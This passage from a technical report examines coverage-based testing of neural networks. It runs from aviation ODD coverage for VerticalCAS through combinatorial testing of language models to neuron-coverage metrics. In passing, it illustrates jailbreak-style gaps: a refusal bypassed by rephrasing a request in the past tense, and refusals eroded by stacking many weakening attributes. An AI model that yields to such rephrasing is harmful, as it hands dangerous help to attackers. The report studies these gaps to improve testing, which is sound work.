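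Their method starts by grouping related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, into one. VerticalCAS has only five parameters, so they skip this step. They then use a dependency analysis to find how the parameters constrain each other. Some dependencies follow exactly from physics. Others are only statistical, and these cannot shrink the space if unlikely combinations count as much as likely ones. In VerticalCAS, the important dependencies follow from how aircraft move. The engineers turn them into constraints that remove combinations, divide each remaining parameter into bins, and check which combinations of bins contain data.

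| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins after abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

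Each altitude bin is 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Ideally, bins would be narrower where a small change matters more for safety, but Stefani and colleagues kept them equal for the demonstration.

Giving two parameters, the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed, a single bin each accounts for 99.7 per cent of the reduction. The paper argues that the previous advisory only keeps the system from switching back and forth between instructions and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. The vertical speed never varied because the other aircraft flew level in all the paper's scenarios. Both steps narrow the eventual claim. A test with one previous advisory now counts for all nine, which again relies on the uniformity premise. Even 100 per cent coverage would concern only encounters with an aircraft in level flight, although the original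 ODD includes aircraft that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute.

The physical constraints come next. A near-collision here requires a vertical separation below 100 feet at the closest approach. Since the other aircraft flies level, the gap can close at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. With τ seconds left, the largest gap from which a near-collision is still possible is

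*h*max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 feet, so a test with the other aircraft 1,000 feet above is unnecessary. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range matters. Another constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the pilot's own aircraft is below the other one and descending. Together, the constraints reduce the number of combinations from 192,000 to 76,416.

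The rule about aircraft moving apart probably discards safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues state that the rules discard none. It excludes half of the vertical speeds at every altitude, so it accounts for 76,416 of the removed combinations, compared with 39,168 for the limit on reachable altitudes. It assumes that the aircraft will keep moving apart, but the purpose of VerticalCAS is to change how an aircraft moves. Suppose a pilot is 300 feet below the other aircraft and descending, with 20 seconds left, and the network wrongly advises a climb. The pilot has time to follow the advice into a near-collision, and a test suite without such encounters could not expose the error.

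The altitude limit also excludes a small share of reachable combinations at its edges. Counting only combinations whose bin centres meet both constraints gives exactly the published total of 76,416, which suggests that the study's program works this way. This rule excludes the bin from 120 to 150 feet when less than a second is left. But a pilot 125 feet below the other aircraft and climbing at full speed, with 0.9 seconds left, would come within 77 feet of it. Keeping every bin that lies even partly within reach would add about 1,100 combinations, a small correction that is easy to make because the constraint is explicit enough for an outsider to recalculate.

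The coverage ratio is

*r* = (required combinations that contain data) / (required combinations),

and coverage is sufficient only when *r* = 1. Stefani and colleagues applied this to 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data reached 6,455 of the 192,000 unconstrained combinations, or 3.36 per cent, and 2,001 of the 76,416 constrained ones, or 2.62 per cent. Nearly two million rows sounds like plenty, but they fall into so few bins that each covered combination holds about 300 of them on average. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figure is no criticism of VerticalCAS.

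The constraints lowered the percentage because they removed more than two-thirds of the combinations that the data had reached. They also reduced the number still to test from 185,545 to 74,415. The program lists these missing combinations, and engineers can run a new simulated encounter for each one and repeat the count until none are missing. As with uncovered code in aircraft software, this list is probably more useful than the percentage.

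EASA's wording about pairs of parameters would require far fewer tests. With the original bins, the five parameters form ten pairs, which have 19,280 combinations of bins in total. Covering them all would take between 6,000 and 19,280 tests, compared with 55 million to cover every combination across all five parameters. But whether two aircraft nearly collide depends on altitude, time and vertical speed together, so tests that include every pair of values can still miss a dangerous combination of three.

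Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. Like code coverage, it shows only that a test reached a given point, which is the first of Voas's three steps. They also point out that inputs spread evenly across the operating domain may not be spread evenly inside the network, which may process two nearly identical encounters quite differently.

### Equal bins or weighted bins

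Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that giving every bin the same weight can lead testers to test conditions that hardly ever occur. They would let a developer leave out improbable combinations if the certification authority agrees. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* instead starts with the operational profile and calls for testing conditions in proportion to how often they occur in use.

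Its introductory example is a program that distinguishes dogs from cats, correctly identifying 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. The supplier has promised 90 per cent accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Both tests cover cats and dogs, but the first tester would accept the program and the second would reject it. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the true accuracy there is 90.7 per cent.

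To apply this to a real ODD, developers divide it into classes and assign each class a probability. If class *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and the system's accuracy in it is *a*ᵢ, the overall accuracy is the sum of *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ over all classes. Developers can also use this formula to reweight old test results, provided that every class that occurs in use contains at least one test, so the weighted approach still requires coverage. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The tester with only 100 dogs could correct 94 per cent to about 90.7, but the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a representative sample of the same size.

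The classes also need their own version of the uniformity premise. Developers should keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. This is weaker than the original premise because it allows a class to contain some failures. But the paper states that such a division is hardly possible to define systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as practical.

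One advantage of sampling from the profile is that the number of tests needed does not grow with the number of bins. Suppose a developer wants to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the true rate is about half that, and the developer accepts a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction. One of the paper's formulas then gives about 3,130 random tests, whether the ODD has a hundred bins or a million.

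The probabilities are harder to get, because a complex ODD, such as that of a driverless train, has too many combinations of conditions for anyone to fill in each probability by hand. In the paper's method, developers instead specify how common each condition is on its own and describe how conditions depend on each other, and an algorithm computes the rest. The results depend heavily on those descriptions. For example, if it rains 20 per cent of the time and is foggy 10 per cent of the time, rain and fog could occur together anywhere from never to 10 per cent of the time. Developers can check such assumptions against measurements, but they have the fewest measurements for rare combinations.

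An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. In another of the paper's examples, a train may miss a person on the track in at most 1 case in 100 million. The system misses people with light skin in 1 case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in 2 cases in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the target, although the system fails one group twice as often as the target allows. Proving that the system meets the target for each group separately solves this. It also restores part of the reasoning behind equal bins, because a group's protection no longer depends on its size.

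Weighted bins suit a "rarely" claim, which sets an upper limit on the failure rate. How often each condition occurs does not matter for a claim that a system copes with every listed condition, which is the more natural claim for collision avoidance. Most flights involve no close encounter, so nearly all tests sampled from ordinary flying would cover situations that require no action from VerticalCAS.

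### What the method depends on

VerticalCAS has five parameters, and engineers can measure or record all of them. Five more parameters with ten bins each would turn 76,416 combinations into 7.6 billion. Stefani and colleagues expect grouping and statistical models to keep larger ODDs manageable, but they have yet to show this. (Another proposal is to split the domain into small "micro-ODDs" and argue for each one.)

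The constraints come from known physics. Engineers can exclude an aircraft 1,000 feet away with 10 seconds left because they know how fast the gap can close. No comparable law rules out a conversation about gardening turning into one about poisoning somebody within three messages, so developers can only guess which combinations are safe to leave out.

Failure also has a checkable definition. A simulator can measure whether two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically, so that part of the test oracle needs no human judgement. The formula for the altitude limit uses the same threshold, so engineers need a definition of failure even to decide what to test.

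A general-purpose model lacks these advantages. There is no agreed list of the parameters that determine how it responds, and people often disagree about whether a response is acceptable. The method of Stefani and colleagues also applies only to parameters that are continuous or have a natural order, such as altitude or brightness. They leave purely categorical parameters for separate treatment, and the obvious ways to describe a request to a language model, such as its topic, language and task, are all categorical.

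## Dividing up the inputs and data of a general-purpose model

To calculate a coverage percentage for a language model, an evaluator first has to list what to cover. Besides the user's latest message, the model's input includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents, web pages or tool results the model has read, so the list has to account for these too.

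### Candidates for the list

The obvious replacement for ODD parameters is a set of attributes of the request, such as its topic, language and length, the kind of user, and the tools the model may use. Some have a natural set of values. For example, the developer decides which tools to connect, and the context window limits the length. Topics have no such set, so the evaluator has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

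An evaluator will notice a missing topic when many requests end up under "other", but a missing attribute is harder to spot. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a poison but answer when someone asks how people used to make it. Few evaluators would have thought to list grammatical tense as an attribute. They could detect the gap by finding two requests that match on every listed attribute, where the model handles one well and the other badly. They should then repeat both requests, because the difference could be due to chance.

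A harm taxonomy lists outcomes to avoid, such as fraud, self-harm or help with weapons. Laws, company policy and past incidents largely determine what goes on it. A new incident may reveal a gap, or testers who deliberately attack the model may find it earlier. Comparing two organisations' taxonomies is an easy way to look for gaps before release, although taxonomies that draw on the same incidents will share some gaps. A taxonomy works best for requests that are obviously dangerous. It is less useful for an AI agent that deletes the wrong files during a routine task, since almost any request that involves files could end that way.

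Some developers publish a document that sets out how their models should behave, and each clause can be a coverage item. This is the closest match to aviation, where engineers derive tests from requirements. A clause also helps the test oracle by giving some indication of what response is acceptable. The developer determines the list of items by writing the document, and reviewers find a gap when they cannot work out from the text how the model should respond to a test. Clauses can conflict, and a suite that tests each one separately may never make the model choose between, for example, answering candidly and protecting someone's privacy. A document with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs, and even covering all of them would miss whatever the writers failed to consider, as happened with the requirements for MCAS.

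Once a model is in use, its developer can group real conversations by similarity and treat each cluster as an item to cover. The list then depends on how people use the model and on the settings of the clustering algorithm. Gaps are easier to see than in the other lists, because the developer can notice when a new conversation resembles no existing cluster and can use statistical methods to estimate how much usage is still unseen. But there are no such data for a new capability before its release. The developer also has to choose the number of clusters. With only 100, a handful of conversations about making pathogens may be grouped into a large cluster of biology homework, and a single homework question would then count as covering both.

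An evaluator can cross these lists, for instance by testing every harm in every language, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

### Covering pairs instead of everything

Suppose an evaluator chooses 20 attributes with five values each. The values can be combined in 5²⁰ ways, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Testing every combination at 1,000 tests a second would take about 3,000 years.

Combinatorial testing sets a lower target. Under *t*-way coverage, the tests must include every combination of values for every set of *t* attributes, whatever values the other attributes take. With *t* = 2, the items to cover are pairs of values such as "in Swahili, about law". Twenty attributes with five values each form 190 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 items. Each test sets all 20 attributes, so it covers 190 items at once.

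In general, *k* attributes with *v* values each give C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ items, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* attributes from *k*. One test covers C(*k*, *t*) of them, so full coverage takes at least *v*ᵗ tests.

| *t* | Items to cover | Items in one test | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 190 | 25 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 1,140 | 125 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 4,845 | 625 |
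| 5 | 48,450,000 | 15,504 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 605,625,000 | 38,760 | 15,625 |

These minimums assume that no test repeats an item, which is rarely possible. A set of tests that achieves *t*-way coverage is called a covering array, and according to NIST, the US standards institute, the size of the smallest one is generally unknown. For 20 attributes, 50 tests are enough to cover all pairs. They can be built from a known array of 25 tests that covers all pairs for six attributes, with one column for each attribute. Each of the 20 attributes gets a different two-digit label that uses only the digits 1 to 6. An attribute takes its values from the column given by its first digit in the first 25 tests, and from the column given by its second digit in the other 25. Any two labels differ in their first digit, their second digit or both, so at least one of the two sets of 25 tests contains every pair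 of values for those two attributes.

Running 50 tests instead of 95 trillion greatly reduces the work, but those 50 tests contain at most 57,000 of the 142,500 three-way combinations, leaving at least 60 per cent untested.

### The assumption that few factors interact

Using fewer tests in this way is safe only if failures depend on few attributes at a time. If the model passes one test in Swahili about law, the evaluator has to assume that it won't fail any other such request because of that combination of language and topic. This assumption is the uniformity premise applied to pairs of values.

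The assumption has good support in conventional software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier collections of failures. One collection held 109 medical device recalls whose records showed what had triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97 per cent of those flaws, and the most complicated one needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, more than 70 per cent of failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

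Kuhn and colleagues argue that covering all *t*-way combinations is effectively as good as testing everything if no failure needs more than *t* conditions. They add that this requires inputs with few discrete values and behaviour that does not depend on complex sequences of events, and that nobody can know the right *t* in advance. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends four-way to six-way coverage for very strong assurance, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

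The medical study left out 233 of its 342 recalls because they lacked detail. A failure that needs eight conditions is hard to reproduce and describe, so such failures may be more common among the excluded recalls. Pairwise testing did less well on an early AI system, the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It found over 80 per cent of two classes of planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces.

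Few factors usually interact in ordinary programs, plausibly because programmers write decisions with few conditions. In the avionics code that Hayhurst and colleagues counted, about four in five decisions had just one condition. A neural network instead adds up contributions from its whole input. Suppose each of the 20 attributes has one value that slightly weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that the model complies when 12 of these values occur together. Six-way coverage guarantees a test with any six of them, but not one with 12. An attacker who keeps adding whatever seems to help may well reach 12. A language model also fails both of Kuhn and colleagues' conditions, since text does not come in a few discrete values and a conversation is a sequence of events.

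### Combinatorial tests on language models

The most direct test of pairwise coverage comes from *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. Wan and Wang damaged the images in five ways, such as blurring them, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each kind of damage had four strengths, which gave 20 damaged versions of each image, 20 of each question and 400 combinations. They ran all 400 combinations for 1,500 questions on four models, so they knew every failure among them and could check how many a smaller test suite would have found.

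One study looked at questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. The two Qwen models in the study failed 26 and 29 per cent of these questions under at least one combination of changes, although they failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the individual tests of combined changes. An average failure rate would not have shown how many questions were affected.

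With four factors (the kind and strength of image damage, and the kind and strength of question damage), 25 tests can cover every pair of values. Across the four models, such suites found on average 51 to 57 per cent of the affected questions. Choosing 25 combinations at random found fewer, 40 to 46 per cent. Starting with the strongest damage found more, 61 to 68 per cent, and ordering the tests by where other models had failed found 66 to 80 per cent. In a separate check on the Qwen models, 11 to 14 per cent of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength still failed under some weaker combination.

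Wan and Wang explain that the failures tended to sit at particular settings of all four factors. That is within the range of four to six that NIST recommends, but covering all four-way combinations of four factors means running all 400 tests. The coverage figure also depends on how the evaluator describes the input. If the factors are "version of the image" and "version of the question", with 20 values each, pairwise coverage already requires all 400. The same 25 tests that reach 100 per cent under one description reach 6.25 per cent under the other. (The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of frontier models.)

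An older model gave a more favourable result on a simpler problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues reordered the options of multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but six orders are enough to place any three options in every possible relative order. The model changed its answer under at least one of the six for 21 per cent of marketing questions and 98 per cent of algebra questions.

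For four subjects, the study also tested all 23 alternatives to the original order. The six orders caught between 78 and 100 per cent of the questions that all 23 caught. The 100 per cent was in algebra, where the model got only 21 of 100 questions right in the original order. That is about what guessing would achieve, and nearly any reordering might have exposed guessing. The study did not compare its six orders with six random ones, so it is unclear how much of their success came from coverage. If answers had depended only on the relative order of three options, and the model had been consistent, the six orders would have caught every case. Some of the missed cases must therefore have involved all four options or randomness.

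Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order. A covering array normally needs to include each combination only once, on the assumption that the software is deterministic. If a combination makes a model fail one time in ten, a single test will probably miss the failure, and it takes 29 independent repetitions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Repeating each of the suite's 50 tests 29 times would take 1,450 runs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open how much repetition language models need.

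### Covering the requirements in a prompt

An evaluator can take coverage items from a text that already states what someone wants, instead of inventing attributes. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that a language model writes from a description. A parser splits the description into requirements, roughly one per sentence. Prompt coverage is the share of these requirements that at least one test addresses.

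To decide whether test *T* addresses requirement *R*ᵢ, they ask a language model whether the test follows from the whole description, and measure how improbable the model finds the answer "yes". This quantity, *H*, is low when "yes" is likely. They then adjust the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a text influences the output, to give *R*ᵢ more weight, and measure *H* again. The test covers *R*ᵢ if

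*H*(*T* | description with *R*ᵢ emphasised) − *H*(*T* | description) < τ,

where τ is a threshold at or just below zero, which they tuned on examples. The idea is that emphasising a relevant requirement makes "yes" more likely, while emphasising an irrelevant one is a distraction.

One of their examples shows why prompt coverage can work better than code coverage. A function should average the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. A faulty program omits the check for *n* greater than *m*. Any ordinary test gives this program 100 per cent statement coverage, because statement coverage counts only the code that is there. Prompt coverage would flag the prompt's sentence about −1 as untested.

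Tambon and colleagues then asked a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to add tests for programs whose faults the existing tests had missed. In one condition the model saw the program with its uncovered lines marked, and in the other it saw the description with its uncovered requirements marked. On programs from the HumanEval benchmark, it detected 43 of 88 faults with the marked requirements and 16 with the marked lines. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 39 and 16 out of 68. The experiment had only these two conditions, so part of the gain may have come simply from directing the model to the requirements instead of the code.

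With marked requirements, the new tests made 81 of the 88 faulty HumanEval programs behave differently from a correct program, but detected only 43 of them. In most of the other cases, the test probably contained a wrong expected answer, so the oracle premise failed.

The study concerns short Python programs and does not test whether a model behaves acceptably in conversation. The same method could in principle measure how far a safety evaluation covers the clauses of a behaviour specification, but a clause such as "be honest" is much broader than "return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*". One test can check the −1 requirement fairly well, while one test of honesty leaves nearly everything about honesty unchecked, yet both would get the same coverage score. The score also depends on a language model's judgement of relevance, so a safety case would need evidence that this judgement is sound.

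### Hulls, spheres and densities

Data coverage measures how well the available inputs, treated as points in a space, fill the operating domain. Developers can apply it to training data as well as to tests. Stefani and colleagues summarise Hirschle and others' comparison of three such measures.

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. It gives a clear boundary but includes any gaps between the points, so points arranged in a ring appear to cover the empty middle. It also scales badly with the number of dimensions. The data must include all four corners of a square to cover it, and all of the more than one million corners of a 20-dimensional cube.

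Another way to measure coverage is to draw a sphere around each point and count the space inside the spheres as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies each sphere's volume by 1,024. The measured coverage can even exceed 100 per cent, for example if someone adds up the volumes of overlapping spheres.

Hirschle and others prefer kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. The resulting density is low where data are scarce, which helps engineers find those regions. Someone still has to choose the width of the bumps and how low a density counts as a gap.

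High coverage becomes harder to achieve on all of these measures as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and an evaluator divides the space into cells with sides of 0.1. One dimension has ten cells, two dimensions have 100, and *d* dimensions have 10ᵈ, because each new dimension splits every existing cell into ten. A billion tests could reach at most a tenth of the cells in ten dimensions, and at most one in 100 billion in 20 dimensions.

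Real inputs occupy only a small part of such a space, since most random arrangements of pixels or letters are noise. Far fewer than 10ᵈ cells may therefore matter, but somebody has to identify them. For VerticalCAS, this was done partly using physics.

Even a reliable account of where data is sparse does not show where a model will fail. In a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined data in which some combinations of features are much more frequent than others. They observed that this skew could raise or lower performance, and that adding data might not remove its effects.

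### Learned spaces

If most of the space is empty, a neural network may be able to learn a smaller space that leaves out the noise. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl trained a network to compress each image into seven numbers and rebuild the image from them. They divided each number's range into *k* intervals that hold equal shares of the training images, which gives *k*⁷ cells. With *k* = 5, that is a manageable 78,125. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test.

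An engineer can use this method to find what the tests are missing. In a demonstration with two numbers and ten intervals each, 45 images of handwritten digits covered 34 of the 100 cells. Turning some of the empty cells back into images showed that the tests contained no 2s or 6s, which Byun and colleagues had left out on purpose. But a kind of image that was absent from the training data is still assigned to some cell, perhaps next to images it does not resemble, and the coverage figure does not reveal this.

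How well the method found failures varied by task. For networks that predict steering angles from road images, suites chosen for coverage of these cells contained roughly two to four times as many failures as random suites. For small photographs, the two kinds of suite contained similar numbers of failures overall, and for handwritten digits, the random suites contained more. The steering tests came from different surroundings than the training images, which probably favoured a method that selects unusual inputs. Choosing the inputs on which a network was least certain was much more effective at finding failures than choosing inputs for coverage.

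Seven learned numbers with five intervals each give 78,125 combinations, but twenty would give 9.5 × 10¹³, as in the earlier example. *t*-way coverage can be applied here too. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method called CIT4DNN, which requires tests to cover combinations of regions in a learned space instead of every cell. For seven numbers with five intervals each, covering pairs means covering 525 items instead of 78,125. This assumes that few of the learned numbers interact, and there is less reason to believe that about numbers learned by a network than about settings on a medical device.

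For text, the nearest equivalent is an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An embedding has far too many dimensions for a grid, so an evaluator would have to compress the embeddings further or cluster them. A cluster of texts with similar meanings is a reasonable coverage item if the model under test behaves similarly on them.

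Wan and Wang's results give some reason to doubt that. In one of their examples, a model correctly located a mouse pad on the left of a picture. It still did so when they either compressed the image slightly or misspelt "side" as "sode" in the question, but when they made both changes, it placed the mouse pad in the middle. An embedding that captures meaning well should put all four versions close together, so a test of any one would normally count as covering the rest.

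An evaluator could instead use the representations inside the model under test, which are more likely to reflect distinctions the model makes. *RACC* (2026) proposes such coverage criteria for safety tests of language models. One of its checks is whether the coverage score responds to the variety of risk types among the tests. This is a sensible minimum, but it uses only risks that somebody has already listed, so a criterion could pass and still fail to respond to an unlisted risk.

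### Undisclosed training data

Developers of leading models generally do not publish their training data, which limits how outsiders can use any of these measures. Outsiders cannot work out where the data are thin and direct tests there. They also cannot divide a learned space into equal intervals as Byun and colleagues did, because those intervals depend on the training images. They could substitute public web text, but would not know how much it differs from the real training data, especially in the later stages of training, when developers often add their own material.

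Secrecy about the training data also weakens the tests. If a test question was in the training data, the model may answer it from memory and fail on a slightly different one. The test then exercises its cell but is poor evidence about the cell's other inputs. To address this, LiveCodeBench regularly adds new problems, and Tambon and colleagues used tasks from 2025. New questions reduce the risk of memorisation without requiring access to the training data, but they do not reveal which kinds of request the data lacked.

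A developer can search its own corpus and report the result in a safety case, but reviewers would have to take the completeness premise on trust unless the developer gives an independent auditor access to the data. A company that builds an aviation product on someone else's language model would not have the data sets that EASA expects applicants to assess. It would also have no operational design domain (ODD) for the model as a whole to compare them with.

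## How neural coverage metrics are computed

A tester with access to a network's internals can measure coverage there instead of dividing up the inputs or the data. The usual items are neurons, small units that each compute one number, called an activation, from the outputs of earlier neurons. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen such metrics since 2017. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give them a common form. A metric divides the network into a set of units *U*, and a function φ gives the extent to which the test suite *T* has covered each unit *u*:

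coverage(*T*) = (1/|*U*|) × Σ φ(*u*, *T*), summed over all units.

The metrics differ in their units and in φ, and some leave out the division.

### A neuron in place of a statement

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced the first of these metrics, neuron coverage. They compare a neuron to a statement in a program, since each takes earlier results and transforms them for later use. A test covers a statement by running it. It covers a neuron by driving the neuron's output above a threshold *t*. If *N* is the set of all neurons,

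NC(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|.

(The formula printed in the paper has "for all *x*", but the text makes clear that one input is enough.)

Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for such a metric with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Few photographs activate both, so random testing would probably not reveal that the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. But a test set can cover both neurons without including a clown, because an ordinary face activates the first and a red car activates the second.

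In experiments by Pei and colleagues, ten random inputs ran all the code of each of 15 networks but covered at most about a third of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. For three image classifiers trained on the large ImageNet collection, neuron coverage was between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of tests better than code coverage does, but these results show only that it is harder to satisfy.

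Neuron coverage is also only loosely comparable to statement coverage. A statement that does not run has no effect on the result, but Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that a neuron below the threshold can still influence the network's answer. Only a neuron whose output is exactly zero passes nothing on. Whether a neuron counts as covered also depends on the threshold the tester chooses, while whether a statement ran is a fact about the program.

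### One network, three tests

Suppose a network has two neurons in its first layer, A and B, which feed two in its second, C and D. Like many real networks, it replaces negative values with zero. During training, every neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1. Three tests produce these invented activations:

| Neuron | Layer | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
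| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

For the same network and tests, neuron coverage falls from 100 per cent at a threshold of 0 to 75 per cent at 0.25, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 25 per cent at 1.

The score can also change when the threshold stays the same. Multiplying everything that goes into B by ten and dividing the weights on its outgoing connections by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged. But B's outputs become 1, 3 and 4, so neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 50 to 75 per cent. MC/DC had the same weakness, since splitting a decision over two lines changed the tests it required.

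Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, avoid this problem in some of their metrics by comparing each neuron with its own range in training. Their *k*-multisection coverage divides that range into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

KMNC(*T*, *k*) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × |*N*|).

With *k* = 4, the example has 16 sections. The tests reach two each for A, B and C and one for D, so coverage is 7/16, or 44 per cent. C's output of 1.2 does not count because it lies outside the training range.

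Two other metrics count only such outliers. Boundary coverage gives every neuron two items, one above its training range and one below it. Strong-activation coverage counts only the upper item. In the example, C produces the only outlier, so boundary coverage is 1/8 and strong-activation coverage is 1/4. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50 per cent here, because no output can fall below zero.

Top-*k* coverage counts a neuron as covered if it is among the *k* most active in its layer on at least one test. In the example, A is more active than B and C is more active than D on all three tests, so top-1 coverage is 50 per cent. Ma and colleagues also count top-*k* patterns, which are the different combinations of top-*k* neurons across all layers. The three tests produce only one of the four possible patterns, "A, C".

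*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC into sign-sign coverage, which measures how many pairs of neurons in adjacent layers a test suite covers. Two tests cover the pair A and D if A and D each switch on or off from one test to the other and no other neuron in A's layer does. A and B are on in every test, so the suite covers none of the four pairs.

| Metric | Items | Covered | Score |
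|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 4 | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 100 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Boundary | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Strong activation | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Top-1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Sign-sign | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The settings matter as much in real networks. One test reaches at most one section per neuron, so full *k*-multisection coverage takes at least *k* tests. Ma and colleagues tried *k* = 10,000 with 5,000 ImageNet pictures, so the score could not have exceeded 50 per cent. The score was 13.5 per cent for one network and 22.8 per cent for another. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, widening each neuron's range by half a standard deviation at both ends cut boundary coverage from 9.1 to 0.7 per cent.

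Choosing finer items does not solve the problem. On both ImageNet networks, the 5,000 pictures produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns, so almost every picture was an item of its own. The uniformity premise, that a pass on one input of an item extends to the others, is then easy to accept because an item has hardly any other inputs. But a new picture would almost certainly have a new pattern, so the tests would support no conclusion about it. Neuron coverage has the opposite problem, because each of its items can contain a large share of all possible inputs, and handling one of them correctly is no reason to expect the network to handle them all correctly.

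### Distance from the training data

Surprise coverage uses an input's activation trace, which is the whole list of activations the input produces. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how far this trace is from the traces of the training data. One of their two measures uses kernel density estimation to estimate how densely the training traces lie around the new one, then takes the negative logarithm of that density, so rarer traces get higher scores.

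The second way is for classifiers and uses distances. Suppose a network labels a new picture "cat". The tester finds the nearest training trace that the network also labels "cat", say at a distance of 2, and then measures from that trace to the nearest one with a different label, say 4. The surprise is the ratio,

DSA = 2/4 = 0.5.

A high ratio means that the picture is far from the known cats compared with the gap between cats and other classes.

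To compute coverage from surprise, the tester chooses an upper limit *U*, divides the range from 0 to *U* into *n* equal buckets, and counts the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With four buckets, tests with surprises of 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4 cover three buckets if *U* is 2, two if *U* is 4, and one if *U* is 8.

Some upper limit on surprise is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. Kim, Feldt and Yoo acknowledge that very surprising inputs may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. Reducing the trace to a single number also loses much of its information. Images of a blurred cat and a cat seen from behind may be equally surprising for different reasons, but testing either one covers the bucket they share.

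### Causal coverage and language models

Causal coverage, which another group proposed in 2023, takes the connections between neurons as its items. The network's design already determines which neurons feed which. The metric measures how many of these connections a statistician could recover from the activations alone:

CC(*T*) = (connections recovered from the tests) / (all connections).

To check the connection from A to C, the method must first separate A's effect from B's, because B also feeds C. It shrinks B's contribution according to how strongly B varies with A, recalculates C, and tests whether C is statistically independent of A. If the test finds that C depends on A, the method counts the connection as recovered. Recovering a connection takes many test inputs, whereas a single input can cover a neuron. The result of an independence test can also change in either direction as data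 accumulate, so this score might fall as well as rise.

Most of these metrics were designed for image classifiers. To apply them to language models, Ren and colleagues had to decide what counts as a neuron in a transformer, the standard language model design. They included the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules, and the feed-forward modules' intermediate values. They left out the queries, keys and values used to compute attention.

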